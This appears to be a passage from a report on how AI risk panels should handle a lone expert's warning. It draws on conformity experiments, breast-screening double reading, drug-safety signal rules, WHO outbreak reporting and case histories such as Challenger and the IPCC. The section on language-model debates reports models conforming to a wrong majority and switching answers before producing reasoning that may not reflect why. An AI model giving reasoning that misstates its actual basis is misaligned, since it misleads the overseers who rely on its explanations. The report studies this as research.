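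It is also much higher than Stasser and Titus's results would suggest. One likely reason is that the lone member faced two colleagues instead of three. Another is that the instructions said one candidate was clearly the best and offered a prize draw for finding them. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* starts from the idea that groups may overlook fewer private facts if they believe the problem has a provable answer. Members of a risk panel rarely believe this about their question, and they can't soon find out whether they were right.

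### Allies, persistence and appointed critics

Having one ally makes it much easier to resist a majority. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants said which of three lines matched a fourth after several of Asch's accomplices all gave the same wrong answer. The participants went along with them about a third of the time. When one accomplice gave the right answer instead, errors fell by about three quarters. They also fell sharply when this accomplice gave a different wrong answer, so breaking the unanimity seems to matter as much as being right. In a 2023 Swiss replication by Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader, participants again erred about a third of the time, but only a quarter of the time when they earned money for correct answers.

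This is a reason not to require a second expert's support before a warning counts. Under that rule, the first expert's warning has no weight while she is alone, which is when she is most likely to give up.

Persistence helps a minority persuade a group, but less than people often assume. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six, two of whom were accomplices who called the slides green. When the accomplices did this every time, the other members said "green" in about 8% of their answers. When they did it only two-thirds of the time, the figure was about 1%. Most people were unmoved even when the accomplices were completely consistent, and a lone dissenter would not have a second person's support. The accomplices were also wrong, so a persistent expert may be no more likely to be correct than one who wavers. Moscovici later reported that a minority could change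 the colours people actually perceived, but Robin Martin largely failed to reproduce that result in the 1990s.

Charlan Nemeth argued that a minority mainly affects how the others think, because disagreement leads them to consider options that neither side has proposed. In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than people who faced a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue the opposite case. But Schulz-Hardt and colleagues caution that such research measures individual thinking, which may not carry over to a group's decision.

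*Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with an appointed devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. On an AI risk panel, a devil's advocate can attack weak arguments for rating a risk "negligible". But if only one specialist has tested the system, the devil's advocate has no test results to contribute, so the role can supplement that specialist but can't replace her.

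### Debates among language models

Researchers have run similar experiments with groups of language models. In the usual setup (described in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, 2025), several models answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and answer again over several rounds. The majority answer in the final round is taken as the group's answer.

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) used logical reasoning problems, where the correct answer ought to prevail. Models that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97% of the time. Among models that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34% of the time, GPT-5 mini 30%, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one mix of models, only 3.6%. This last figure measures how rarely members of a wrong majority change their minds, but *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites it as a sign of something slightly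 different, that models abandon correct answers to conform. In the original experiment, models in a minority were better at keeping a correct answer than at correcting a wrong one. All three models are now well behind the best available, and the stronger ones did better, so newer models may be easier to persuade with a good argument.

Batra, Thukral and Kumar (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, compared debate with letting each model reconsider alone for the same number of rounds. They tested three open-weight models on 2,400 questions covering knowledge, moral judgment and safety. On the non-numeric questions with a reference answer, debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on the models' first answers. But compared with reconsidering alone, debate raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Someone who saw only the final answers in those cases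 could not tell whether any model had ever disagreed.

The models often seemed to switch answers before working out a reason. Batra and colleagues made them pick an answer before writing their reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B, one of the smaller models, changed its answer, this early pick matched the new answer 65% of the time in debate, compared with 22% when the model reconsidered alone. The written reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to why a model gave up a dissenting answer.

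Several changes might protect a correct minority. Stronger models help, and letting each model reconsider alone avoids some of the false unanimity. Batra and colleagues also found that a source's stated track record influenced the models more than its professional status, so labelling answers with their source's past accuracy might help a reliable dissenter, but only if it has a track record. *Minority Sentinel* looks for cases where the majority vote should be overturned. It cites research in which debate was no more accurate than independent answering when both used the same method to combine answers, which suggests that the hard part is recognising the right answer among those already given.

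### A warning that nobody can prove in the meeting

The expert with the pathogen warning meets only some of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. She can show her colleagues what the AI system told a novice, and anyone who has done that laboratory step can judge whether the advice is sound. That part of her warning is close to an intellective problem. But if she is the only member who knows both AI and biology, few of the others can recognise a correct answer. The details may also be too dangerous to circulate, and repeating her test with ten novices would take longer than the meeting. No demonstration could settle whether the system makes mass harm likely within a year, because that is a matter of judgment.

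It would therefore help to separate the part of a warning that colleagues can check from the part they can't. The specialist can write out every step of the checkable part, since incomplete arguments persuade far fewer people. Members who lack the background to judge it should be able to answer "I am not sure", which leaves them freer to follow someone who knows more.

When a lone dissenter fails to persuade a panel, how much that counts against her depends on the kind of question. Suppose an observer gives her a 30% chance of being right before the discussion. On a logic puzzle, a correct member might persuade the group 95% of the time and a mistaken one 5%, so failure would lower her chance of being right to about 2%. On a forecast of catastrophe, a correct expert might succeed 30% of the time and a mistaken one 10%, so failure would lower her chance only to 25%. These rates are invented,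 but they show why a panel that remains unconvinced after an hour's discussion may have learned very little about whether the danger is real.

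## Records from cancer screening, drug safety and outbreak reporting

A panel that rejects a lone warning of catastrophe may never learn whether it was right to do so. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer usually find out, because follow-up reveals many of the tumours they missed. Their records show how many cancers would be missed if another radiologist had to agree with each suspicion, and how many healthy women would be spared further tests. Drug regulators and public health agencies have less complete records, but both have rules about when a single report is enough to start an inquiry.

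### Two readers for each mammogram

In breast screening, a specialist reads mammograms (breast X-rays) of women who have no symptoms and recalls those who may have cancer for further tests. Most of the women recalled do not have cancer. Many European programmes have two specialists read every mammogram. If they disagree, a third reader or a small group decides whether to recall the woman, a step called arbitration or consensus.

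Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women screened in Norway. Two radiologists each score every breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and a score of 2 or more from either sends the case to a consensus discussion. Screening found 3,024 cancers, of which 697 (23%) were flagged by only one radiologist. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied 1.1 million women in England, and their totals imply that the share there was about 12%.

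The table compares the results of three rules per 1,000 women screened. Both countries use arbitration. The figures for the other two rules follow from the counts of who flagged which women.

| Rule | Recalled, Norway | Cancers found, Norway | Recalled, England | Cancers found, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers must flag | 29 | 4.8 | 34 | 7.6 |
| Arbitration | 41 | 6.2 | 41 | 8.6 |
| Either reader's flag is enough | 103 | 6.2 or more | 69 | 8.6 or more |

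In Norway, requiring both readers to agree would spare 11 women per 1,000 from recall but miss 1.4 cancers. In England, it would spare seven and miss 1.1. This would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer were less than about seven times as bad as recalling a healthy woman, based on the Norwegian figures, or about five times as bad, based on the English ones. A missed cancer may still be found later, but by then it may have grown or spread.

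Acting on every flag is much harder to justify. In Norway, it would have meant recalling another 30,242 women whom the consensus discussion had dismissed. Of these women, 117 had a cancer diagnosed before their next screening and 277 had one found at that screening. Even if recall had caught all 394 cancers early, about 76 healthy women would have been recalled for each one. The real ratio is probably worse, because some of these tumours may not have been visible yet and further tests can miss cancers. Another 59 women were cleared by such tests and then diagnosed before their next screening.

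Arbitration can even lead to fewer recalls than using one reader. According to *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018), which covers 805,206 of the English women, the first reader alone would have recalled 48 women per 1,000. Recalling everyone either reader flagged would have raised this to 62, but arbitration reduced it to 41. Of the cancers found, 9% were flagged only by the second reader.

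Counting cancers may overstate the value of a lone flag, because the tumours that only one reader notices tend to be less dangerous. In Norway, their median diameter was 11 mm, compared with 14 mm for those both readers flagged. A quarter were ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), compared with 16% of the others. Some of these might never have caused harm. There is no particular reason to expect the dangers that only one expert on an AI risk panel notices to be milder.

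### How often arbitration dismisses a correct flag

In the Norwegian records, screening found cancer in 0.6% of all the women, 1.9% of those flagged by only one radiologist and 16% of those flagged by both. Women with a lone flag therefore had about three times the average risk, even though the other radiologist had looked at the same images and seen nothing worth discussing.

The consensus discussions dismissed three-quarters of the lone flags. Among women with a lone flag, they recalled 697 who had cancer and dismissed 97 who later had an interval cancer and 243 whose cancer was found at the next screening. They kept between 67% and 88% of the correct flags, depending on how many of the cancers found at the next screening were already present. They also recalled about 23% of the flagged women without cancer. The investigator in the earlier calculation did better on both counts, confirming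 90% of real dangers and 5% of harmless cases.

A dismissed flag also remains informative. The odds of an interval cancer were 2.4 times as high for women whose flags were dismissed in discussion as for women whom neither radiologist had flagged. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest that such women might benefit from personalised follow-up, which is possible only if the programme keeps a record of dismissed flags.

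A Dutch study shows that a review can miss many cancers. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, had pairs of radiographers, the staff who take the images, read 106,093 mammograms before two radiologists read them without knowing what the radiographers had decided. The radiographers flagged 713 mammograms from women the radiologists had not referred for tests, and two radiologists then reviewed these with the radiographers' findings. They referred 122 of the women, and 36 had cancer. Among the 591 they did not refer, 28 had a cancer that matched what the radiographers had noted or that appeared at the next screening. The review therefore caught 36 of 64 cancers, or 56%.

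Referring all 713 women would have meant testing about 20 healthy women for each of those 28 cancers. Duijm and colleagues thought this would still be cost-effective, because the Dutch programme already referred so few women. The radiologists may have discounted the radiographers' opinions, or the signs may have been hard for any radiologist to see. Either way, asking members of the group that missed a danger to review a warning about it is a weak check.

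The value of a lone flag also depended on who raised it. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader detected. Months of screening experience had almost no correlation with the number of cancers a radiologist found. The reef study likewise found that years of experience were a poor guide to accuracy. An AI risk panel has few confirmed warnings, so it can't easily identify its best members by their track records, as a screening programme can.

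### Whether the second opinion is independent

In some English screening centres, the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Cooper and colleagues used this variation to test whether the second opinion was independent. When the first reader recommended recall, second readers agreed 67% of the time if they could see that decision and 61% if they could not. When the first reader had not recommended recall, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

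In the Delphi experiments, people moved towards the majority, which would tend to suppress a lone warning. At the screening centres, seeing that a colleague had flagged a case made the second reader more likely to flag it too. At most of these centres, a case flagged by both readers skipped arbitration, so the apparent agreement removed a check. Centres where second readers could not see the first decision recalled 39.6 women per 1,000 after arbitration, compared with 41.6 at the other centres, and found about as many cancers. But their first readers were also less inclined to recall women, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

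With more than two readers, combining independent votes can be more accurate than relying on any one reader. Wolf, Kurvers and colleagues measured this in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, using 16,813 readings of 182 mammograms by 101 American radiologists. On average, a radiologist flagged 76% of the cancers and 34% of the healthy women. Groups of five caught 86% of cancers when the quorum, the number of votes needed to flag a woman, was set to keep false alarms at about the same level. With a higher quorum, they caught about 76% and flagged only 23% of healthy women. Groups did better than their best member, but adding readers beyond nine brought little further gain.

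Wolf and colleagues suggest having two people read each mammogram and, only if they disagree, having a larger group vote independently. This would avoid the social pressure of a consensus meeting. But the false alarm rate in this test was far higher than in English or Norwegian practice, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

A second opinion is more useful when it comes from a source that makes different mistakes. In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI tool read each mammogram, and radiologists discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. The figures in the first two columns below come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The third column multiplies the first two.

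| Flagged by | Share recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

In the third and fourth rows, two of the three readers raised a flag. A woman was more likely to be recalled after discussion if both radiologists had flagged her, but cancer was found about seven times as often when the flags came from one radiologist and the AI. Two radiologists with similar training can misread the same harmless feature in the same way. Part of the difference may also reflect the AI's skill, since the absence of an AI flag was good evidence that a woman was healthy.

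The radiologists were also more sceptical of the AI than its record justified. They recalled fewer than one in 20 of the women whom only the AI had flagged, a third of the rate for women flagged only by one radiologist. Even so, they found twice as many cancers per AI-only flag as per flag from a lone radiologist. The true difference in cancers per flag may be larger, because any cancers among the women who were not recalled would be found only during follow-up.

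### Giving a lone AI flag a second look

Several screening programmes have tested AI tools that can make a person look at a case again but cannot recall anyone themselves. These trials show in practice how escalating a warning differs from acting on it.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, ran such a system alongside routine double reading for 10,889 women in Scotland. The AI flagged 1,345 women whom the human readers had not recalled. Two or three people then reviewed each of these cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 from routine screening. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where the human readers had decided against recall.

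About 90% of these checks took no more than a minute, and the recorded times add up to at most 18 hours, or less than two hours of review per extra cancer. Each reviewer's time counts separately, but the total is still small. The study does not yet have follow-up results for the 1,290 women whose flags the reviewers dismissed, so nobody knows how many of those flags were correct.

Germany uses a similar AI "safety net". A radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If the radiologist sees nothing suspicious but the AI rates the image as highly suspicious, an alert marks the area and the radiologist must accept or reject the alert. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report that radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts among 260,739 women and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts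 led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 15% of recalled women in the study as a whole.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled women at about the same rate. The radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the comparison provides weaker evidence than a randomised trial would. Some of the researchers also worked for the company that makes the AI.

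Better evidence comes from a Swedish randomised trial of 105,934 women, in which an AI tool sorted mammograms for reading by one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% with standard double reading. Both methods cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The rate of interval cancers was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference may be due to chance. A programme can therefore do without a second human reader for many cases if it has another way to identify those that need one.

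A second review helps only if the reviewers can recognise the danger. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced one of the two human readers with Google's AI in a study of past mammograms from 45,602 women in London. They counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later to see whether a flag was an early warning. The human reader or the AI flagged 32% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 9% were still marked for recall after arbitration. For cancers found at the next screening, the share fell from 34% to 8%.

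Overall, arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms and 117 correct flags, or 33 false alarms for each correct flag. That may well be a reasonable trade, but the step meant to check the AI also removed most of its potential for earlier detection.

The researchers examined 84 women whose cancers the AI had flagged before human reviewers overruled it. In 36 of them, the AI had marked the wrong place. These flags count as correct in the statistics, but the reviewers had good reason to reject the evidence they were shown. In 24 others, the AI had marked only the cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the AI could help. A human dissenter's prediction may likewise come true for reasons unrelated to the mechanism she described. A record of lone warnings should therefore note both whether the danger was real and whether the dissenter's reasons were correct.

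### Three reports, or one

Drug regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect that a medicine has caused harm. They receive so many that they use disproportionality analysis to find patterns worth investigating. The *PV Glossary* from Qinecsa, a drug-safety company, describes this analysis as a way to generate hypotheses, which specialists then follow up by assessing individual cases.

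A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the drug that describe the event of interest, and b is the number that describe other events. The numbers c and d are the equivalent counts for all other drugs. Suppose a new drug has 200 reports and one of them, or 0.5%, describes liver failure, compared with 0.1% of reports about other drugs. The ratio is then 5.

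In 2001, Stephen Evans and colleagues published a widely used rule that treats a drug and an event as a possible signal only if the ratio is at least 2, a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation, and there are at least three reports. The new drug has a high ratio but fewer than three reports. The three-report minimum is a corroboration requirement applied to cases instead of experts.

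This is because a single report can arise by chance. If the new drug were harmless, an average of about 0.2 of its 200 reports would mention liver failure. The chance of at least one such report would be 18%, and of at least three about 0.1%. A regulator who screens thousands of drug-event combinations would get a great many false alarms if one report were enough.

But if the drug made such reports five times as common, the chance of at least one among the 200 would be 63%, and the chance of at least three would be only 8%. If reports arrive at a steady rate, the third takes on average three times as long to arrive as the first. If doctors report only one case in ten, about 30 patients will have fallen ill by the time three reports arrive.

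Three reports may not be independent observations either. A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer can all report the same case, and news coverage of a suspected side effect can prompt more reports. *Comparative Analysis of Neuropsychiatric Adverse Reactions Associated with Remdesivir and Nirmatrelvir/Ritonavir*, which uses the European database of these reports, adds that the reports can be inaccurate and that nobody knows how many people took the drug. A count of reports therefore cannot show how common a side effect is.

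The European Medicines Agency (EMA) makes an exception for "designated medical events", which are serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA's *Signal management* describes the list of these conditions as a "safety net", and reports of them get special attention whatever the statistics show, so even one can prompt a review. The list had 62 entries when EMA released it, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. They include liver failure, blindness and anaphylactic shock. The single report of liver failure in the example would therefore fail the three-report test but still get a reviewer's attention.

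Because the list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, a single report is informative. Suppose 10,000 people take a new drug for a year. If a condition normally affects one person in a million each year, the chance of seeing even one case by coincidence is about 1%. A single case of headache would not be informative, since many of those people would have headaches without the drug.

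The list also has to stay fairly short. If each of 62 conditions had a 1% chance of occurring by coincidence in a year, nearly half of all harmless drugs would produce at least one false alarm that year. Regulators can tolerate these false alarms if they respond by reading the case report carefully, but not if they respond by withdrawing the drug.

### How often first reports turn out to be right

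In 1982, the physician G. R. Venning examined suspected side effects that four leading medical journals had first reported in 1963. Of 47 based on anecdotal evidence, 35 (about three-quarters) later proved clearly correct. This rate is not comparable with the 2% of lone flags in Norwegian screening that led to a cancer diagnosis, because radiologists flag anything that might deserve discussion, whereas Venning's doctors had thought their cases worth writing up and journal editors had agreed to publish them. Single observations can therefore be reliable after this kind of filtering, but the three-quarters figure does not apply to every suspicion a doctor has.

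Yoon Loke and colleagues carried out a similar exercise in 2006, with a less encouraging result. They took 63 suspected side effects that doctors had described in medical journals in 1997 and looked for later research. For 52 of them, or 83%, nobody had published a detailed evaluation. Controlled studies supported the suspected link in only three cases. Most of the other 60 warnings had never been properly tested, so the lack of support doesn't show that they were false. An organisation that doesn't investigate its warnings can't count them as hits or false alarms, so it can't learn how good they are.

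Case reports have nevertheless strongly influenced decisions. Igho Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed 462 medicines withdrawn because of harmful effects and found in 2016 that the supporting evidence was anecdotal in about 70% of cases. A regulator who had insisted on controlled studies would have had little basis for most of these withdrawals. Regulators often had several reports, however, so the finding doesn't mean that one was usually enough. It also doesn't show how reliable case reports are, because the review left out drugs that stayed on the market after a false alarm.

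### Reporting a single case of disease

The International Health Regulations require countries to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about outbreaks that could spread across borders. Under Annex 2, countries must report even a single case of four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS.

For other events, national officials ask four questions: whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO. Some diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, always require this assessment.

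The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) amended the regulations. The changes took effect in September 2025, except in states that rejected them (WHO, 2024). The two-of-four test is unchanged. The amended text, in a copy published by the Council of the EU, now lists clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause among the events that officials must assess. A country's duty to assess can therefore begin before it identifies the disease.

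National authorities must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Article 6 requires them to notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment (reproduced in WHO, 2023, with the changes governments were then proposing).

Annex 2 requires corroboration but doesn't require a second witness. A suspected case of a listed disease must meet WHO's case definition, which for a new influenza subtype means laboratory confirmation. The two-of-four test requires a second worrying feature of the same event, and one well-placed observer can report both features. If an AI risk panel used a similar test, the twelfth expert's pathogen warning could qualify because the potential harm is severe and the finding is unexpected, even if none of her colleagues had seen the evidence.

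Notifying WHO also doesn't commit anyone to closing a border. WHO's Director-General can ask an Emergency Committee whether the event is an international emergency. The committee should include an expert nominated by the affected country, which may present its views but may not ask to postpone the meeting. The Director-General must send the committee's views to all participating countries. An AI company under review could have similar rights, including a hearing, but no power to delay the process.

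The annex's obvious weakness is that governments assess outbreaks in their own territory. An outbreak can lead to restrictions on travel and trade, the subject of the fourth question, so a government may have a strong reason not to report one. It is also hard to measure how well the rule works. If a country reports one case and contains the disease, the warning may look like a false alarm afterwards, and no test equivalent to a biopsy can show whether it was.

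### What AI risk panels can and cannot borrow

Breast screening is close to the best case for requiring a second expert to agree with a warning, because both readers see the same images, are trained in the same task and look for the same signs. Even so, requiring agreement would miss between an eighth and a quarter of the cancers that the English and Norwegian programmes find. Under the same rule, an AI risk panel whose members have seen different evidence should expect to lose a larger share of its correct warnings, though we cannot tell from these records how much larger.

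An AI risk panel also couldn't work out the right threshold from its own results. Suppose a panel assesses 50 systems a year and a tenth of them attract a lone warning. If 2% of those warnings were correct, as in Norway, the panel would see one correct lone warning every ten years on average. The Norwegian programme had nearly 36,000 lone flags to learn from. Its staff also knew how common breast cancer was, whereas nobody knows the base rate for AI catastrophes.

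Feedback on AI warnings is also slower and less certain than feedback in cancer screening. A woman recalled after screening usually learns within months whether she has cancer, and follow-up over the next two or three years reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. If a company delays an AI system because of a warning and no catastrophe follows, the warning may have been wrong or the delay may have prevented the catastrophe.

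Lone warnings about AI may also be harder to check than flags in cancer screening. A reviewer can look at a mammogram again in 30 seconds, so it is reasonable to check more than 100 flags for each cancer found. A laboratory study with novices could take weeks and pose its own risks. An AI panel could still read every lone warning and ask the dissenter what she saw, then reserve slow or risky tests for warnings that still seem credible afterward.

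EMA's list and Annex 2 are easier to copy because neither needs a large set of past cases from the panel. Both name the events for which one report is enough before anyone knows who will raise the alarm or whose product it will concern. But medicine could draw on conditions that drugs had already caused and diseases that had already spread, while an AI panel would have to choose events that seem likely to precede a catastrophe, such as a novice completing a dangerous laboratory step with a system's help. Such a list would make it easier to escalate dangers that experts have already imagined. A lone warning about something nobody had thought to list would need another route, as Annex 2 provides for diseases of unknown cause.

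## Case histories of lone warnings, right and wrong

Nobody keeps a record of every warning of disaster, including the dismissed ones, as screening programmes do for their flags. Most of the evidence therefore consists of individual cases that people investigated afterwards. These cases can still show how a procedure loses a correct warning or acts on a mistaken one. In several of the best-known cases, the "lone" dissenter was a small group.

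### Ice sheets in the 2007 climate report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected in its 2007 report that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. This range covered the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets. It left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would slide into the sea much faster, which the models of the time could not simulate well.

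Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes, when policymakers also needed to understand more extreme possibilities. Rapid ice loss had already affected sea level over the previous 15 years. In early 2002, a large section of Antarctica's Larsen B ice shelf disintegrated in about a month, and the glaciers behind it then sped up. Ice-sheet models captured neither event. Yet the top of the IPCC's range for sea-level rise had fallen from 88 cm in its 2001 report to 59 cm, so the projection looked more certain even as observations exposed a gap in the models. Oppenheimer and colleagues noted that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation to explore what the models left out. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reproduces much of their argument.

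The IPCC's summary acknowledged in words that the ice sheets might contribute more, but its numerical range excluded this, so a reader who remembered only "59 cm" would have missed the caveat. *A closer look at the IPCC report*, a 2008 reply in *Science*, called several of the critics' statements misleading and disputed that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

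The critics were insiders. IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* describes them as a few members of the panel, and Michael Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports. The glaciologist John Mercer was closer to a lone warner. In 1978, he suggested that global warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet and raise sea level by several metres. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) recalls that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, although it was not obvious who was right. Mercer also said that an early sign would be ice shelves breaking up along the Antarctic Peninsula from north to south. The collapse of Larsen B fitted that prediction, though it is much weaker evidence that the whole ice sheet will collapse.

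Sea level rose faster than the IPCC had projected. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, cites satellite measurements of 3.2 mm a year between 1993 and 2011, compared with the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0 mm. This suggests the projections were too low, but it can't show whether a rise of several metres is likely.

The IPCC later changed how it reports extreme outcomes. Its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100 under very high emissions. It also said it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 m, which it described in a "low-likelihood, high-impact" storyline, an account of how a physically plausible extreme could unfold. One of the IPCC's sources was an elicitation of 22 ice-sheet experts that used Cooke's performance weighting. Nobody will know the actual rise by 2100 for decades, but the critics were right that the 2007 range left out something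 important.

Oppenheimer and colleagues compared the episode to the ozone hole. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss with models of reactions between gases. Most researchers had discounted reactions on the surfaces of particles, and nearly all the models left them out. After scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, these reactions turned out to be what the models were missing. When models all omit the same process, their agreement is weak evidence that the omission doesn't matter.

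### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would make the rubber O-rings in the booster joints too stiff to seal in time. The worst leakage of hot gas past a seal had occurred on a launch a year earlier at 53°F (12°C), and the forecast for this launch was far colder.

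NASA managers challenged the evidence during a conference call, partly because there had also been a leak on a launch at 75°F (24°C). Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One told the vice-president for engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and four managers then voted to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. The officials who made NASA's final decision never heard about the objection. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

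Roger Boisjoly is the best-known dissenter, but several engineers opposed the Challenger launch, and Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A corroboration requirement would not have excluded their warning, because more than one expert supported it. They were overruled because the decision moved to a smaller group that did not include them.

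They also left out evidence that would have strengthened their case. The discussion that night covered only flights with seal damage, which had occurred at both low and high temperatures. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also counted flights without damage, and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal and colleagues used the records available before the launch to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic seal failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with about 2% at 60°F.

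### The dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. Most concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research disagreed. Its dissent was reassuring, but it was also a warning that the agencies were about to raise a false alarm.

Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to this and more likely to be for artillery rockets, and INR accepted their view. The department also took this view of the tubes, which were the most important technical question, but it sided with the majority on the wider question, citing other evidence. INR was therefore alone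 only in its overall conclusion.

The classified estimate handled the dissent well, naming INR and setting out its reasons at some length. But a public version released the same month said only that most specialists believed the tubes were for enrichment and some did not. Readers could not tell that the doubters included the government's own centrifuge experts. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it.

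INR did not dissent from the estimate's claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which was also wrong, so its success on one question was a poor guide to its judgment on the others.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe an alarm that nearly every expert supported. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists also theorized that epidemics came roughly every 11 years and that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and both theories implied an epidemic around 1976.

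In March, an advisory committee at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) considered vaccinating the whole country, and most members were in favour. One suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was wary of injecting anything into 200 million people. Judging by the minutes, the committee never really discussed this idea. By some accounts, the CDC's director and a few members talked about it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. President Ford then met leading experts, who voted unanimously for the programme. Many of them felt he had already decided.

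The pandemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the CDC suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, the CDC had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

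The dissenter was right that the country could have waited, but his plan might have failed in a real pandemic. In 1957, health workers had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began. Although the alarm proved false, the decision to vaccinate could still have been reasonable, because the programme was cheap compared with the losses it might have prevented. Its initial budget was $135 million, and the 1968 pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of such a loss, the programme would have been worthwhile at any chance of a pandemic above about 7%, ignoring side effects.

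Still, the vote was weaker evidence than it looked, because the experts relied on the same outbreak and the same theories. Hansen and Tickner conclude that officials should discuss dissenting views openly before they decide. The dissenter's plan also separated preparing for a danger from acting as if it had arrived, a distinction close to that between escalating a warning and acting on it.

### The MMR vaccine and autism

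In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal. It suggested a possible link between the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, bowel disease and autism. In some cases, parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of vaccination. The paper did not claim to prove a link, but Wakefield publicly called for doctors to give the three vaccines separately.

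Health agencies kept recommending the combined vaccine while researchers tested the claim. Hansen and Tickner report that a series of large studies found no link, and that the smaller studies that supported a link had serious flaws. In 2004, ten of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the paper's interpretation. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010 after Britain's medical regulator found that Wakefield had acted dishonestly.

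MMR vaccination rates fell even though no government restricted the vaccine. In England, the share of two-year-olds who had received it dropped from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. Even when health agencies check a warning without acting on it, they can't stop the public from acting on it first.

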